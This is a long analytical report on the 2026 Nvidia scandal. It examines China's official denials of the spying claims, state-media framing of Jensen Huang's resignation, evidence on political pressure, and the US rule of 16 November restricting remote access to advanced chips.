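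Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November, according to a company filing reported in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). If that is the date in California, where Nvidia has its headquarters, the board acted no later than 16:00 on 12 November in Beijing, either before Mao began to speak or soon after. There is no sign that she knew, and the BBC's question did not mention a resignation.

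The briefings up to 25 November contain no known foreign ministry comment on the resignation itself. The first opportunity was on 13 November, when Bloomberg's reporter asked about CNN, the data centre and export controls, but neither the reporter nor Mao mentioned Huang's departure. The ministry came closest on 18 November, when AFP asked about a statement by Nvidia's interim chief executive that the company would stop shipping the H200 to China. Guo replied that China had already set out its position of principle on US chips many times, according to 新浪网's *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026). When Huang returned, Guo told Bloomberg on 24 November that the ministry had no comment, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's record.

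The foreign ministry thus left the question of Huang's position to the company but treated the spy allegation as China's concern. Only state media coverage could support a claim that "Beijing" welcomed or regretted the resignation.

### What the public evidence supports

Almost all the evidence for the allegation comes from unnamed American officials who spoke to journalists. They told The New York Times that Alice Huang was giving information to Beijing. The Financial Times also linked Jensen Huang to a Chinese citizen and technology executive, according to AFP's question of 9 November. A second report adds some support, but both newspapers may have relied on the same intelligence, in which case the second report confirms that the assessment exists, not that it is correct. The US government has not published the intelligence.

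CNN's sources cast doubt on the conclusion. According to the summary that Bloomberg's reporter read to Mao, they said the intelligence agencies were still trying to understand Alice Huang's relationship with the Chinese government, the material collected on her did not prove she was spying for Beijing, and calling her a spy was "over-torqued", or exaggerated. These sources were also anonymous and could have had reasons to play the matter down, just as the first report's sources could have had reasons to play it up.

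The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "giving information to Beijing" covers several kinds of behaviour. An intelligence service may recruit someone, tell her what to find out and pay her, or it may occasionally question a well-connected businesswoman when she comes home. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support and assist state intelligence work, so a Chinese executive would find it hard to refuse such questioning. Most people would call her a spy only if Chinese officials had sent her to get the information. American agencies might have solid evidence that it reached those officials and still not know whether they had sent her.

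Official American statements do not settle this. The Justice Department had reached no conclusion by 12 November, and its caution extends to any inquiry by the FBI, which is part of the department and handles counter-intelligence inside the United States. An open inquiry shows only that officials consider a suspicion worth pursuing.

The best-known evidence on the other side is the Nvidia board's statement that it had no reason to believe national security or company secrets had been compromised, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The board made the statement on 8 November, the day it opened its investigation, before the investigators could have found much. A company in that position also wants to reassure its customers and shareholders. More importantly, the board was talking about whether secrets had got out, not whom Alice Huang was working for, and an agent can fail to obtain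 any secrets. She might also have been after something other than chip designs. Jensen Huang regularly discussed export policy with the president, and Beijing would have valued an account of those conversations.

Jensen Huang's admission of an affair makes the alleged relationship more likely to be real, but has no bearing on whether the woman reported to anyone. If Bloomberg's report is right, the Shanghai data centre is evidence of smuggling, not of spying.

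Guo's word "unsubstantiated" is a fairly accurate description of the public record. Nobody outside the two governments can check the central claim, and people with access to the intelligence reportedly disagree about what it proves. But nothing in the public record supports his stronger claim that the allegation is a slander.

Mao's accusation of fabrication is less credible. Even the sceptics CNN quoted described real intelligence that others had overstated. President Trump had not acted on the findings and had publicly sided with Jensen Huang, which is also hard to reconcile with a government plot to invent a spy as an excuse for new restrictions. At that stage, the politicians most eager to link the findings to chip exports were in Congress.

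Mao could have defended a weaker charge, that some officials may have presented an uncertain assessment as a firm one. Officials who leak intelligence usually want something, and this leak suited anyone who thought Nvidia's chief executive had too much influence over export policy. Overstating the assessment would be consistent with CNN's report and would make the affair a pretext in a loose sense, but it would not mean that anyone had fabricated the intelligence.

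### How much a blanket denial is worth

Guo's denial on 30 October does not make the spying allegation any more or less likely, because Beijing had every reason to reject it whether or not it was true. An admission would have exposed the operation, put the agent at risk of prosecution and embarrassed Xi shortly before he was due to receive Trump.

Even if the spokesperson, Guo, believed the denials, that would be little evidence that they were true. Intelligence services keep their sources secret from most of their own government, and a diplomat who runs press briefings has no need to know them.

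Guo and Mao issued general denials, which are less useful than denials that others can check. They did not say that Alice Huang had never had contact with the Ministry of State Security, or explain when she returned to China and why officials reportedly knew where she was. A false statement on these points could later have been exposed, whereas a general denial carried very little risk. The briefings do show that Beijing wanted to reject the claim quickly, keep its answers short and avoid threats in the days before a summit.

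The wording of the foreign ministry's denials has had little to do with the outcome of earlier cases. In October 2018 the United States announced that Belgium had extradited Xu Yanjun, whom it accused of working for the Ministry of State Security and trying to steal aircraft engine technology from the American manufacturer GE Aviation. The ministry said the US had made up the accusation. In November 2021 a federal jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu of conspiring to commit economic espionage and attempting to steal trade secrets, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

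In September 2020 US prosecutors charged Baimadajie Angwang, a New York police officer born in Tibet, with acting as an illegal agent of China by reporting on Tibetans in the city to Chinese consular officials. The foreign ministry called this a fabrication too. Angwang spent about six months in jail before getting bail. In January 2023 the prosecutors dropped the case, citing further information that they did not make public. Their decision does not prove that the ministry was right, but it meant that they were no longer pursuing the accusation in court. The ministry had answered both accusations in much the same way within days, and the American courts took more than two years to show which one would hold up.

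## How state media explained the resignation

The foreign ministry is not known to have commented on Jensen Huang's departure, so the Chinese explanation came from state media, mainly Global Times and the English-language weekly Beijing Review. They claimed that political pressure had overridden a company's decision, that Washington treats ethnic Chinese executives as suspects, that the US government would now steer Nvidia's China business, and that China would hardly feel the effects. Accounts from inside Nvidia contradict much of the first claim. The other three have more evidence, though less than the articles implied.

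### The articles of 9 to 23 November

Global Times began making this argument on 9 November, three days before Huang resigned, in an unsigned commentary titled *Is investigation into Jensen Huang about counter-espionage* (2026). It began with the weak public evidence for the spy claims, which rested on anonymous sources, and asked why they had surfaced then and who stood to benefit. It suggested that Huang's Chinese heritage might have made ordinary business ties look suspicious, and that Democrats who wanted to slow the building of data centres might gain from an investigation. Senator Warren had long wanted Huang to testify, and her party's victory in the midterm elections on 3 November would make it easier to subpoena him.

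The commentary also cited Singapore's home affairs ministry, which had denied a Wall Street Journal report that officials there had investigated Alice Huang, a businesswoman linked to Megaspeed. Singapore's authorities had held her passport for months, but readers of the commentary could easily conclude that they had no interest in her.

More commentary followed within a day. The Global Times asked in an editorial why the rumour had appeared just as relations between China and the US were improving. Hu Xijin, the paper's former editor, called Huang a "political sacrificial lamb" in a fight between the two American parties (Feng, *The defense of Jensen Huang begins in Beijing*, 2026). On 10 November, Deng accused members of Congress of "McCarthyist logic", a reference to the American hunt for communists in the 1950s (*US lawmakers' China chip push over Nvidia CEO's personal controversy*, 2026).

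After Huang resigned, Global Times shifted its focus from his treatment to what it meant for others. Its unsigned article *Today Jensen Huang, tomorrow who?* (2026) appeared on the morning of 13 November, less than 14 hours after the first reports of his resignation. The writers described a pattern in which an individual case stirs up public debate and someone then invokes national security to present it as a systemic risk. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had said on X that he wanted to know how Huang and others at Nvidia "may have put U.S. national security at risk". The writers objected that the word "may" let Schumer cast suspicion without establishing any wrongdoing. They predicted that other technology entrepreneurs who did not fully share Washington's political agenda could be next.

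Zhang's analysis, published two hours later, applied the argument to Nvidia. Zhang acknowledged that the company had given no reason for the resignation, and wrote that political pressure and media reports "may have played a decisive role", using "may" much as Schumer had.

Two other Global Times articles dealt mostly with business. *After Jensen Huang's resignation, global chip sector may enter a new period* (Chen and Yin, 2026), published late on 13 November, reported three experts' views on Nvidia's management, AI investment and the openings for rival chipmakers. None of the experts blamed politics for Huang's exit. *Nvidia succession turmoil* (Chen, 2026), published two days later, covered the search for a successor. Nvidia's shares had fallen for six straight weeks, their longest losing streak since 2012, and more than 108,000 people had signed a petition for Huang's return. Chen presented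 the disorder as a warning about politics spilling into company affairs.

Beijing Review's *Another Chip in the Wall* (2026), by Eric Hovagim, is dated 23 November, the day Nvidia reinstated Huang. Hovagim set the scandal aside and used the resignation to argue that Washington manages the chip industry while preaching free markets. He also argued that US export controls have helped Chinese chipmakers, and that global companies build their plans around China's market whatever the US does.

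Hovagim opened, however, with a remark Trump had made on *60 Minutes*. Trump said his administration had warned the head of a big AI company, whom he did not name, to kiss his wife and children good night and get ready for jail. Hovagim hinted that this was Huang, because few heads of top American AI companies have both a wife and children. This is very thin evidence, and Hovagim dates the interview to 9 November, when Trump was telling reporters that Huang was "a very high-quality person".

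The Global Times articles relied heavily on outside experts, none of whom spoke for the government:

| Date | Expert | Position | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Shen Yi | Fudan University | US media presumed guilt and turned a private affair into a spy story |
| 10 November | Chen Hong | East China Normal University | US lawmakers were using the allegations to justify more restrictions |
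| 13 November | Ma Jihua | Telecoms analyst | Politics overrode a company's decision, but the direct effect on China's chip market will be limited |
| 13 November | Chen Jing | Technology and Strategy Research Institute | Control over Nvidia's business decisions may be passing to the US government |
| 13 November | Liu Dian | Fudan University | Nvidia will struggle to replace a founder who ran so much himself |
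| 13 November | Liu Shaoshan | Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Society | Nvidia keeps its technical lead, but big customers may speed up work on their own chips |
| 13 November | An Bo | Nanyang Technological University, Singapore | Turmoil at Nvidia could make finance for American AI projects more expensive |
| 15 November | Zhou Mi | Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, a commerce ministry think tank | Political uncertainty makes companies less willing to take technical risks |
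| 15 November | Xiang Ligang | Technology industry alliance in Beijing | Political interests may have been involved, but nobody has established that they were |

The writers and experts disagreed about who was responsible for Huang's resignation. Hu blamed a fight between the parties, the 9 November commentary pointed towards Democrats wary of AI, Zhang's analysts mentioned "radical anti-China politicians", and Hovagim hinted at Trump. They seem to have shared the theme of American politics but not a detailed account of what had happened.

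### Did political pressure force Huang out?

Lawmakers pressed Nvidia before the resignation. Three Republican chairmen of House committees asked Huang for a private briefing, to be held on 18 November. On 9 November, Warren and Banks called for tougher export controls and said that Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese operative raised "important questions NVIDIA must answer". By the next day, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had also demanded answers, according to Percival. On 12 November, the day Nvidia announced the resignation, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said there was a growing consensus on limiting chip exports. Schumer's post came after the announcement.

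None of these politicians is reported to have asked Huang to resign. They wanted information from him and tighter rules on chips, and Schumer made clear that the questions would continue after Huang left. They came from both parties, which fits poorly with Hu's picture of a man caught between Democrats and Republicans. Trump, the most powerful politician involved, was on Huang's side. Li (2026) told Global Times readers in *US media's 'Chinese spy' allegations after Nvidia CEO admits to affair* that Trump had called Huang an "honorable guy" on 8 November.

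The theory that someone timed the scandal for after the midterms, which Feng found in both Beijing and Washington, is also doubtful because the New York Times published its first report on 29 October, five days before the vote.

The fullest account of the resignation is Bloomberg's *Whatever. I don't care* (2026), and politicians play little part in it. Most of Nvidia's directors were long-time investors, business partners or friends of Huang, and were reluctant to act or even comment on the spy reports. Huang had been denying an affair to colleagues since late 2025. On 6 November the Financial Times cited US officials who said his relationship with Alice Huang had been romantic. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, confronted him at his house, and Huang confessed. Most directors still did not want to take a public position until Teter told them they had to.

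When the board opened its investigation on 8 November, it also declared its "confidence in Jensen and his leadership team", according to Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had Third Affair*. Three days later, The New York Times reported that Huang had also had a relationship with Kimberly Powell, Nvidia's vice-president for health care. The directors met remotely that same day, talked late into the night and left him no choice but to resign, Bloomberg reported. After he had gone, Reuters' *Former Nvidia CEO Huang had a relationship with a second employee* (2026) added another case.

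The order of events is strong evidence against Ma's claim. The board kept Huang in his job for almost two weeks after the spy allegation, and it did not remove him when senators demanded tougher controls. It acted within a day of learning from the press about his relationship with an employee. American boards have removed chief executives over such relationships in cases with no connection to China. Brian Krzanich resigned as head of the American chipmaker Intel in 2018 after the company learned of his past relationship with an employee.

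Zhang's analysis, the "tomorrow who?" piece, Chen and Yin's article and Chen's report on the succession all leave out Powell and the relationship with an employee. Their readers saw references to Huang's "private life" or "personal issues", and to one woman whom American officials suspected of spying. Leaving out the most likely immediate cause makes politics look like a much better explanation.

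Later accounts also cite Huang's conduct. Wired reported that the board's main concern was his dishonesty, according to The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang* (2026). Directors had asked him about Alice Huang a year earlier, and he had kept denying any improper involvement. Harvey Jones, the board's chair, told staff on 18 November that the board had to accept Huang's resignation because of his personal conduct and lack of candour.

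Huang told the Senate on 3 December that he had left voluntarily, and pointed to his relationship with an employee. Raw Story's *Insiders sharply undercut MAGA-friendly CEO's blockbuster testimony* (2026) relayed a report by the news site Semafor that at least one director had pressed him to quit before the meeting. A source said Huang had been warned to prepare his resignation or possibly be fired. These accounts differ on how free his choice was, but in all of them the pressure came from his directors or his conscience. Much of this also comes from anonymous sources, the weakness that Global Times found in the spy reports, but Jones addressed the whole company and Huang testified under oath.

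A more limited version of the Chinese claim is defensible. US officials talked to the Financial Times about the romance, which led Huang to confess, and his confession showed that he had denied it to his board for a year. Without those leaks, he might still have been chief executive on 12 November. The officials may have had political reasons for leaking, and directors may also have feared a year of hearings under a Democratic Congress. Xiang cautioned that political involvement was possible but unproven, which fits this evidence much better than Ma's certainty.

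Global Times's claim that politicians were using the scandal to seek tighter controls was better supported, since Warren and Banks did so openly. Analysts outside the Chinese state press expected more such efforts. The Star's *Will Nvidia former CEO Jensen Huang's affair become another 'spy balloon' saga* (2026) reported warnings that American hardliners could exploit the allegations, and one analyst feared a diplomatic freeze like the one in 2023 after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. The Star's *Jensen Huang's departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) noted that lawmakers were then debating a major defence bill, giving them an opportunity to act.

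But Percival pointed out that Chen Hong offered no evidence that politicians had orchestrated the controversy. The resignation also cannot have prompted the rule on remote access, which was already in preparation. Zhang cited The Information's report on the rule, including its date, as one of the signs that the scandal was leading to tighter controls.

### Are ethnic Chinese executives treated as suspects?

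Global Times gave no evidence that Huang's ethnicity had influenced investigators. Neither of its opinion pieces quoted an Asian American, though some spoke publicly about the case, and their experiences support part of the complaint.

Tang (2026) interviewed several Asian American women for the Associated Press article *Asian American women feel the impact of Nvidia CEO affair scandal*. April Moh, a board member of the civil rights organisation Stand with Asian Americans, said that colleagues had questioned women in technology about the security of their laptops when they visited China. Someone had jokingly asked another woman, "So, are you a spy?" Misa Chien, who founded a network for Asian American women leaders, expected the story to harm how people viewed these women, whether or not the allegation was true. May-lee Chai, a writer and professor at San Francisco State University, objected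 to a collage circulating online of chief executives with their Asian partners, because it implied that the wives resembled a suspected spy. KQED's *For Some Asian Americans in Tech, Nvidia Scandal Ignites Fears of Blame* covered similar worries among technology workers.

Global Times had argued that the most accomplished and influential people were the most exposed. The women Moh described had neither Huang's wealth nor his access to the president. Their experiences are better evidence of ethnic suspicion than Huang's, because nothing connected them to the affair except being Asian and, in some cases, travelling to China.

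American investigators have also wrongly accused people of Chinese descent. *The US Government Has a Track Record of Falsely Accusing People* (Wilkins, 2026) described the case of Hu Anming, a Chinese-Canadian physicist whom the University of Tennessee dismissed in 2020. FBI agents had followed him for nearly two years and found no evidence of spying. The courts eventually cleared him of six felony charges, and he regained an academic post. Wilkins thought this record justified close scrutiny of the claim about Alice Huang, but also wrote that Nvidia had a compelling reason to push Jensen Huang out.

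Jensen Huang's case is a poor example of suspicion based on ancestry, because officials had other grounds for asking about him. Shen Yi told Global Times that the affair had no connection to the computing-power business, but the woman had run Megaspeed, which US authorities were already investigating. Feng cited an estimate from the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, an American research group, that Megaspeed bought $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia equipment between 2022 and 2025. Huang had also once held a government security clearance. According to Raw Story, he told the Senate that he left the relationship off his clearance paperwork because lawyers had advised him that he did not need to report it.

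An executive of any background would have faced questions about this. In 2020 the news site Axios reported that a suspected Chinese agent had cultivated several American politicians, including Eric Swalwell, a white Democratic congressman. Investigators did not accuse him of wrongdoing, but the Republican Speaker later kept him off the House Intelligence Committee over the reported link.

None of this rules out prejudice in how officials first came to suspect Huang or in how the public reacted. Establishing prejudice would require the investigators' records or a closely matched case involving an executive who was not ethnically Chinese, and Global Times presented neither.

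### Will Washington steer Nvidia, and will China notice?

Events soon supported Chen Jing's prediction that control would shift "from the company to the US government". The rule on remote access came out three days later, Nvidia said it would stop shipping the H200 to China, and the board consulted the government before bringing Huang back. Chen Jing expected Congress to use the episode to tighten restrictions, but he did not foresee that government influence would also help to restore Huang, the best-known advocate of selling chips to China.

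Washington already had more say than the word "shifting" suggests. Hovagim listed several examples from before the scandal. In August 2025 the Trump administration made export licences conditional on Nvidia and its American competitor AMD handing over 15% of their revenue from chips sold to China. That month it also took an $8.9 billion stake in Intel. Nvidia later gave $25 million towards Trump's new White House ballroom and asked for anonymity. These examples are much stronger evidence for Hovagim's argument about a managed market than his guess about the jail threat.

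He and the Global Times writers were less critical of the Chinese government's role. Chen's report on the succession ended by urging companies to base their decisions on demand, technology and commercial interests rather than "political calculations". At the time, a Chinese internet company that wanted more H200s was waiting for Beijing's permission. Hovagim did mention Beijing's restrictions on the chip, but described them as strengthening domestic suppliers.

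Ma's forecast of a limited effect on China is reasonable if it refers only to Huang's departure. Changing Nvidia's chief executive did not change which chips Chinese companies could import, and legal H200 sales already brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the latest quarter, according to Hovagim. That figure also weakens Hovagim's claim that global companies organise their strategies around China regardless of American policy.

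The forecast is much weaker if it covers the tighter controls that Zhang expected to follow, because IDC still put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at about a third. Hovagim nevertheless quoted Huang's April remark that export bans had left Nvidia's share at zero.

Chinese users also depend on Nvidia in ways that official sales do not capture. Hilton wrote in *Jensen Huang* (2026), published in the British magazine Prospect, that the scandal had spread alarm in China about losing access to Nvidia's software and tools, for which 1.5 million Chinese developers have reportedly signed up. She also cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that up to a third of China's AI computing power may depend on smuggled American chips. If that is roughly right, a crackdown on smuggling could hurt Chinese developers more than the loss of legal H200 sales. Hovagim predicted "a near-term squeeze"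 for China, followed by faster progress towards self-reliance.

### Written mainly for readers abroad

The articles were plainly meant for foreign readers. Beijing Review exists to explain China to them, and Hu made his "sacrificial lamb" remark in English on X, which China blocks. The Global Times built its case from Schumer's post, Reuters reports and a headline in The Hill, a Washington political newspaper. It also appealed to values Americans would recognise, such as the presumption of innocence and the independence of private companies.

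Media in other countries also carried the paper's message. The Russian state outlet Sputnik ran the witch-hunt commentary on 10 November under the same headline (Sputnik's *Is Investigation Into Jensen Huang About Counter-Espionage*, 2026). In India, Hindustan Times' *China's state-run newspaper denies Beijing's link to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's affair* (2026) reported that Global Times had dismissed any connection between China and Huang's personal conduct.

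Some Western commentators made related arguments. Feng reported that Marko Jukic, an analyst at the consulting firm Bismarck Analysis, thought Huang was caught in a "vicious business battle" between Nvidia and the leading AI laboratories. Munchau (2026), in *Beware the Jensen Huang propaganda*, complained that nobody had produced evidence for the spy story. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, argued that the scandal was crowding out debate about whether export controls work, but he also blamed Beijing for steering its companies away from Nvidia.

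Others drew the opposite lesson. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, asked why the United States put up with Chinese espionage without even a public rebuke. *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the most important scandal was Nvidia's long campaign to sell its best chips to China, which was public knowledge before the affair was. Global Times was therefore joining an existing American argument, and much of its case also appeared in Western publications with no tie to Beijing.

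Other state outlets were more restrained in at least some of their coverage. Xinhua's English report of Guo's denial on 9 November contained no theory about witch hunts, and the Chinese-language reports by Xinhua and CCTV did not mention the affair. It is unclear whether Xinhua, CCTV or People's Daily also ran Chinese-language commentary blaming American politics for the resignation.

The argument had reached Chinese readers by early December. After the Senate hearing, a popular commentator who writes as Niu Tanqin published an essay titled "The Disciplining of Jensen Huang Has Begun" on the social media platforms WeChat and Weibo. ChinaTechNews.com described the essay as part of a state-aligned effort to present the hearing as a witch hunt and a warning to ethnic Chinese business leaders everywhere (*How Beijing's Top Propaganda Proxy Turned Jensen Huang's Brutal Senate Grilling*, 2026).

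## The US rule of 16 November on remote access to chips

On 16 November, four days after Jensen Huang resigned, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued the tighter controls that Global Times had been expecting. The rule has two main parts. One requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The other requires a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. American officials were working on the data-centre requirement at least two months before newspapers reported the spy allegation.

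### The gap in the earlier controls

American export controls were designed for goods and software that cross borders. BIS stated in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore legally rent them by the hour in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, as Stanciuc explained in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (2026).

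For an AI developer, renting chips is a close substitute for owning them. A Chinese developer can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and copy it back for use in China without importing the chips.

Washington had already dealt with a related gap. In May 2025 the Trump administration decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. After that, Chinese companies may have been able to buy advanced chips without a licence through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that companies headquartered in China needed a licence for their subsidiaries too, and a spokesperson told reporters that this had been the law since 2023, according to Quartz (2026). The guidance made clear that Chinese companies needed a licence to own these chips abroad, but they could still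 rent them without one.

### A licence for serving Chinese customers

The new control applies to the chips, not to the rental contract. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will give certain foreign companies "a significant volume of computing power". These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is one of more than 20 such countries, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of it. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance therefore counts as Chinese, and data centres have to investigate who owns their customers.

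The rule covers data centres anywhere that serve companies from the embargoed countries, which is why it matters to operators in Malaysia or Thailand. Some early coverage, including Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrongly described the restriction as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

A data centre can also come under the rule after it has bought its chips. Suppose a Malaysian operator imports 2,000 chips for local customers and a year later rents them to a Chinese developer. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer even though the chips have not moved, so the operator needs a licence. This applies even if the operator took no part in the original export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule still covers the chips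 if they are built into a foreign-made server.

BIS will decide rental applications case by case with no presumption of refusal, so the administration can be strict or generous as relations with Beijing change. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in stronger terms than its text supports. "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy," he said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

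The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. ByteDance and Alibaba would clearly benefit, since both depend on such systems. But the same chips can also train a large AI model, so an operator relying on the exemption will need to know what its customer is running.

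The rule took effect on 19 November, the last day of the Shenzhen summit, when the government published it in the Federal Register, not on 16 November as the Associated Press reported. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". An operator in Thailand may be hard for an American court to reach, but the threat of restrictions could still deter it because it will probably want to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips.

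Morrison Foerster also warned that BIS had made "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese customers remotely. Operators who had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions had reason to worry about past business as well as future contracts.

### What 12 million TPP means in chips

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US government's measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Chips usually handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so their TPP is similar for either.

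An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre could thus supply Chinese customers with up to 757 H200s without a licence. In practice operators buy these chips in servers of eight, so they could supply up to 94 servers. The rule of January 2026 that eased the H200's sale to China mentions the chip by name and covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, which is consistent with the H200's score, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). More powerful chips use up the allowance faster, and any chip above the January ceiling would reach the limit with fewer than 575 units.

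BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work and data as a single system. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by dividing 1,000 H200s for a Chinese developer equally between two linked buildings. Sites that are not linked each have their own allowance, which may encourage operators to split up their Chinese business. A developer could then rent 700 chips at each of several unlinked sites, but would struggle to train one large model on them, because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results.

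It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to several combined. The rule's summary refers to computing power supplied to "companies", while its fuller description refers to "an entity". Two unrelated Chinese firms that each rent 500 H200s from the same data centre would be over the limit together but under it separately. Morrison Foerster advised the industry to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS aggregates computing power.

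The limit is low by the standards of China's internet companies. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August, roughly 13 times as many as a data centre may supply without a licence. A university group or start-up could work comfortably below the limit. BIS was evidently trying to cover anyone able to train a leading model without restricting ordinary cloud customers.

### Licences for five countries

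The second part of the rule deals with smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

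Companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an American ultimate parent are exempt in all five countries if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centres in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor needs a licence for the same chips. The exemption does not cover the first part of the rule, so the American company still needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese developer.

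BIS also warned governments that it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. This is awkward for Singapore, which is on the list even though it had helped American investigators. In June 2025 Commerce Department agents and Singapore police carried out checks at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, the departments of Commerce and Justice said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

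The five-country licence may cost Nvidia more than losing Chinese sales of the H200, which were already under 1% of its data-centre revenue. South-East Asian data centres buy Nvidia's newest products, and Megaspeed had been its largest customer in the region. According to the same government statement, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025.

Nvidia seems to have gone further than the new rule required when it said it would stop shipping the H200 to China. BIS's summary of the rule does not include such a ban, and the January policy had allowed these sales under licence. Congress was demanding answers and the board was investigating, so the company had little to lose by giving up a small, controversial business.

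A less noticed change will make it harder for Chinese companies to have foreign factories manufacture the processors they design. Factories that make and package advanced chips for other companies must presume that certain designs are restricted AI chips unless there is good evidence that they are not. The new rule removes some ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. Beijing's plan to replace Nvidia with domestic designs depends partly on manufacturing, so this provision affects its industrial policy more directly than the limit on renting chips does.

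### How much do Chinese companies rent?

Nobody has published a reliable total for the computing power Chinese companies were using remotely. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) pointed out that the Commerce Department did not estimate it. The department may not have known the figure. Its BIS enforcement team had begun to list the countries where Chinese firms were using Nvidia chips remotely only in August, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*.

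Megaspeed's purchases suggest how many chips one supplier could have offered Chinese customers. Johnson cited reports of deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, while the Center for Advanced Defense Studies estimated $4.6 billion. Even if each chip cost $50,000 including its share of the server, which is probably too high, $4.6 billion would buy 92,000 chips, about 120 times the new limit measured in H200s. Investigators have been trying to establish how many of them Megaspeed rented out and how many ended up in China, so the figure doesn't measure what Chinese customers used.

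Beijing's own limits on H200 imports had made foreign data centres more important, since Chinese developers short of chips at home had good reason to look for capacity in Malaysia or Thailand. The US rule restricted access to this capacity, which the Chinese government had come to rely on. This helps to explain why China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, after months of saying little about the H200.

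### Did the scandal produce the rule?

Several news organisations presented the rule as a consequence of Huang's resignation. The summary of *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it "the first policy response to the scandal". *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (CBS News, 2026) reported that his exit had heightened concern about rented computing in South-East Asia.

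In 2025 Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and the House passed it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as well as the latest American systems. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and also using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. BIS's enforcement team began its review a few days later. By 28 August The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had reported that officials were preparing a rule.

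The New York Times first reported on Alice Huang on 29 October, 18 days before BIS released a 132-page document. Even without the August article, it would be hard to believe that officials had started from nothing in that time. The administration had been preparing this restriction for months, for other reasons, which counts against Mao Ning's claim that the spy story was a pretext for restricting technology.

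The scandal probably did affect the timing. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested on 11 November that the move could help the department answer its critics. One of those critics was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. On 16 November Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Once Megaspeed was in the headlines, delay was politically damaging at home, which it had not been in August.

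The official announcement hints at the same quarrel. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the term the Trump administration requires for AI.) Agencies seldom say that others wrote their rules. Commerce may have been giving credit or declining responsibility, but either way the statement suggests that officials outside the department had taken charge.

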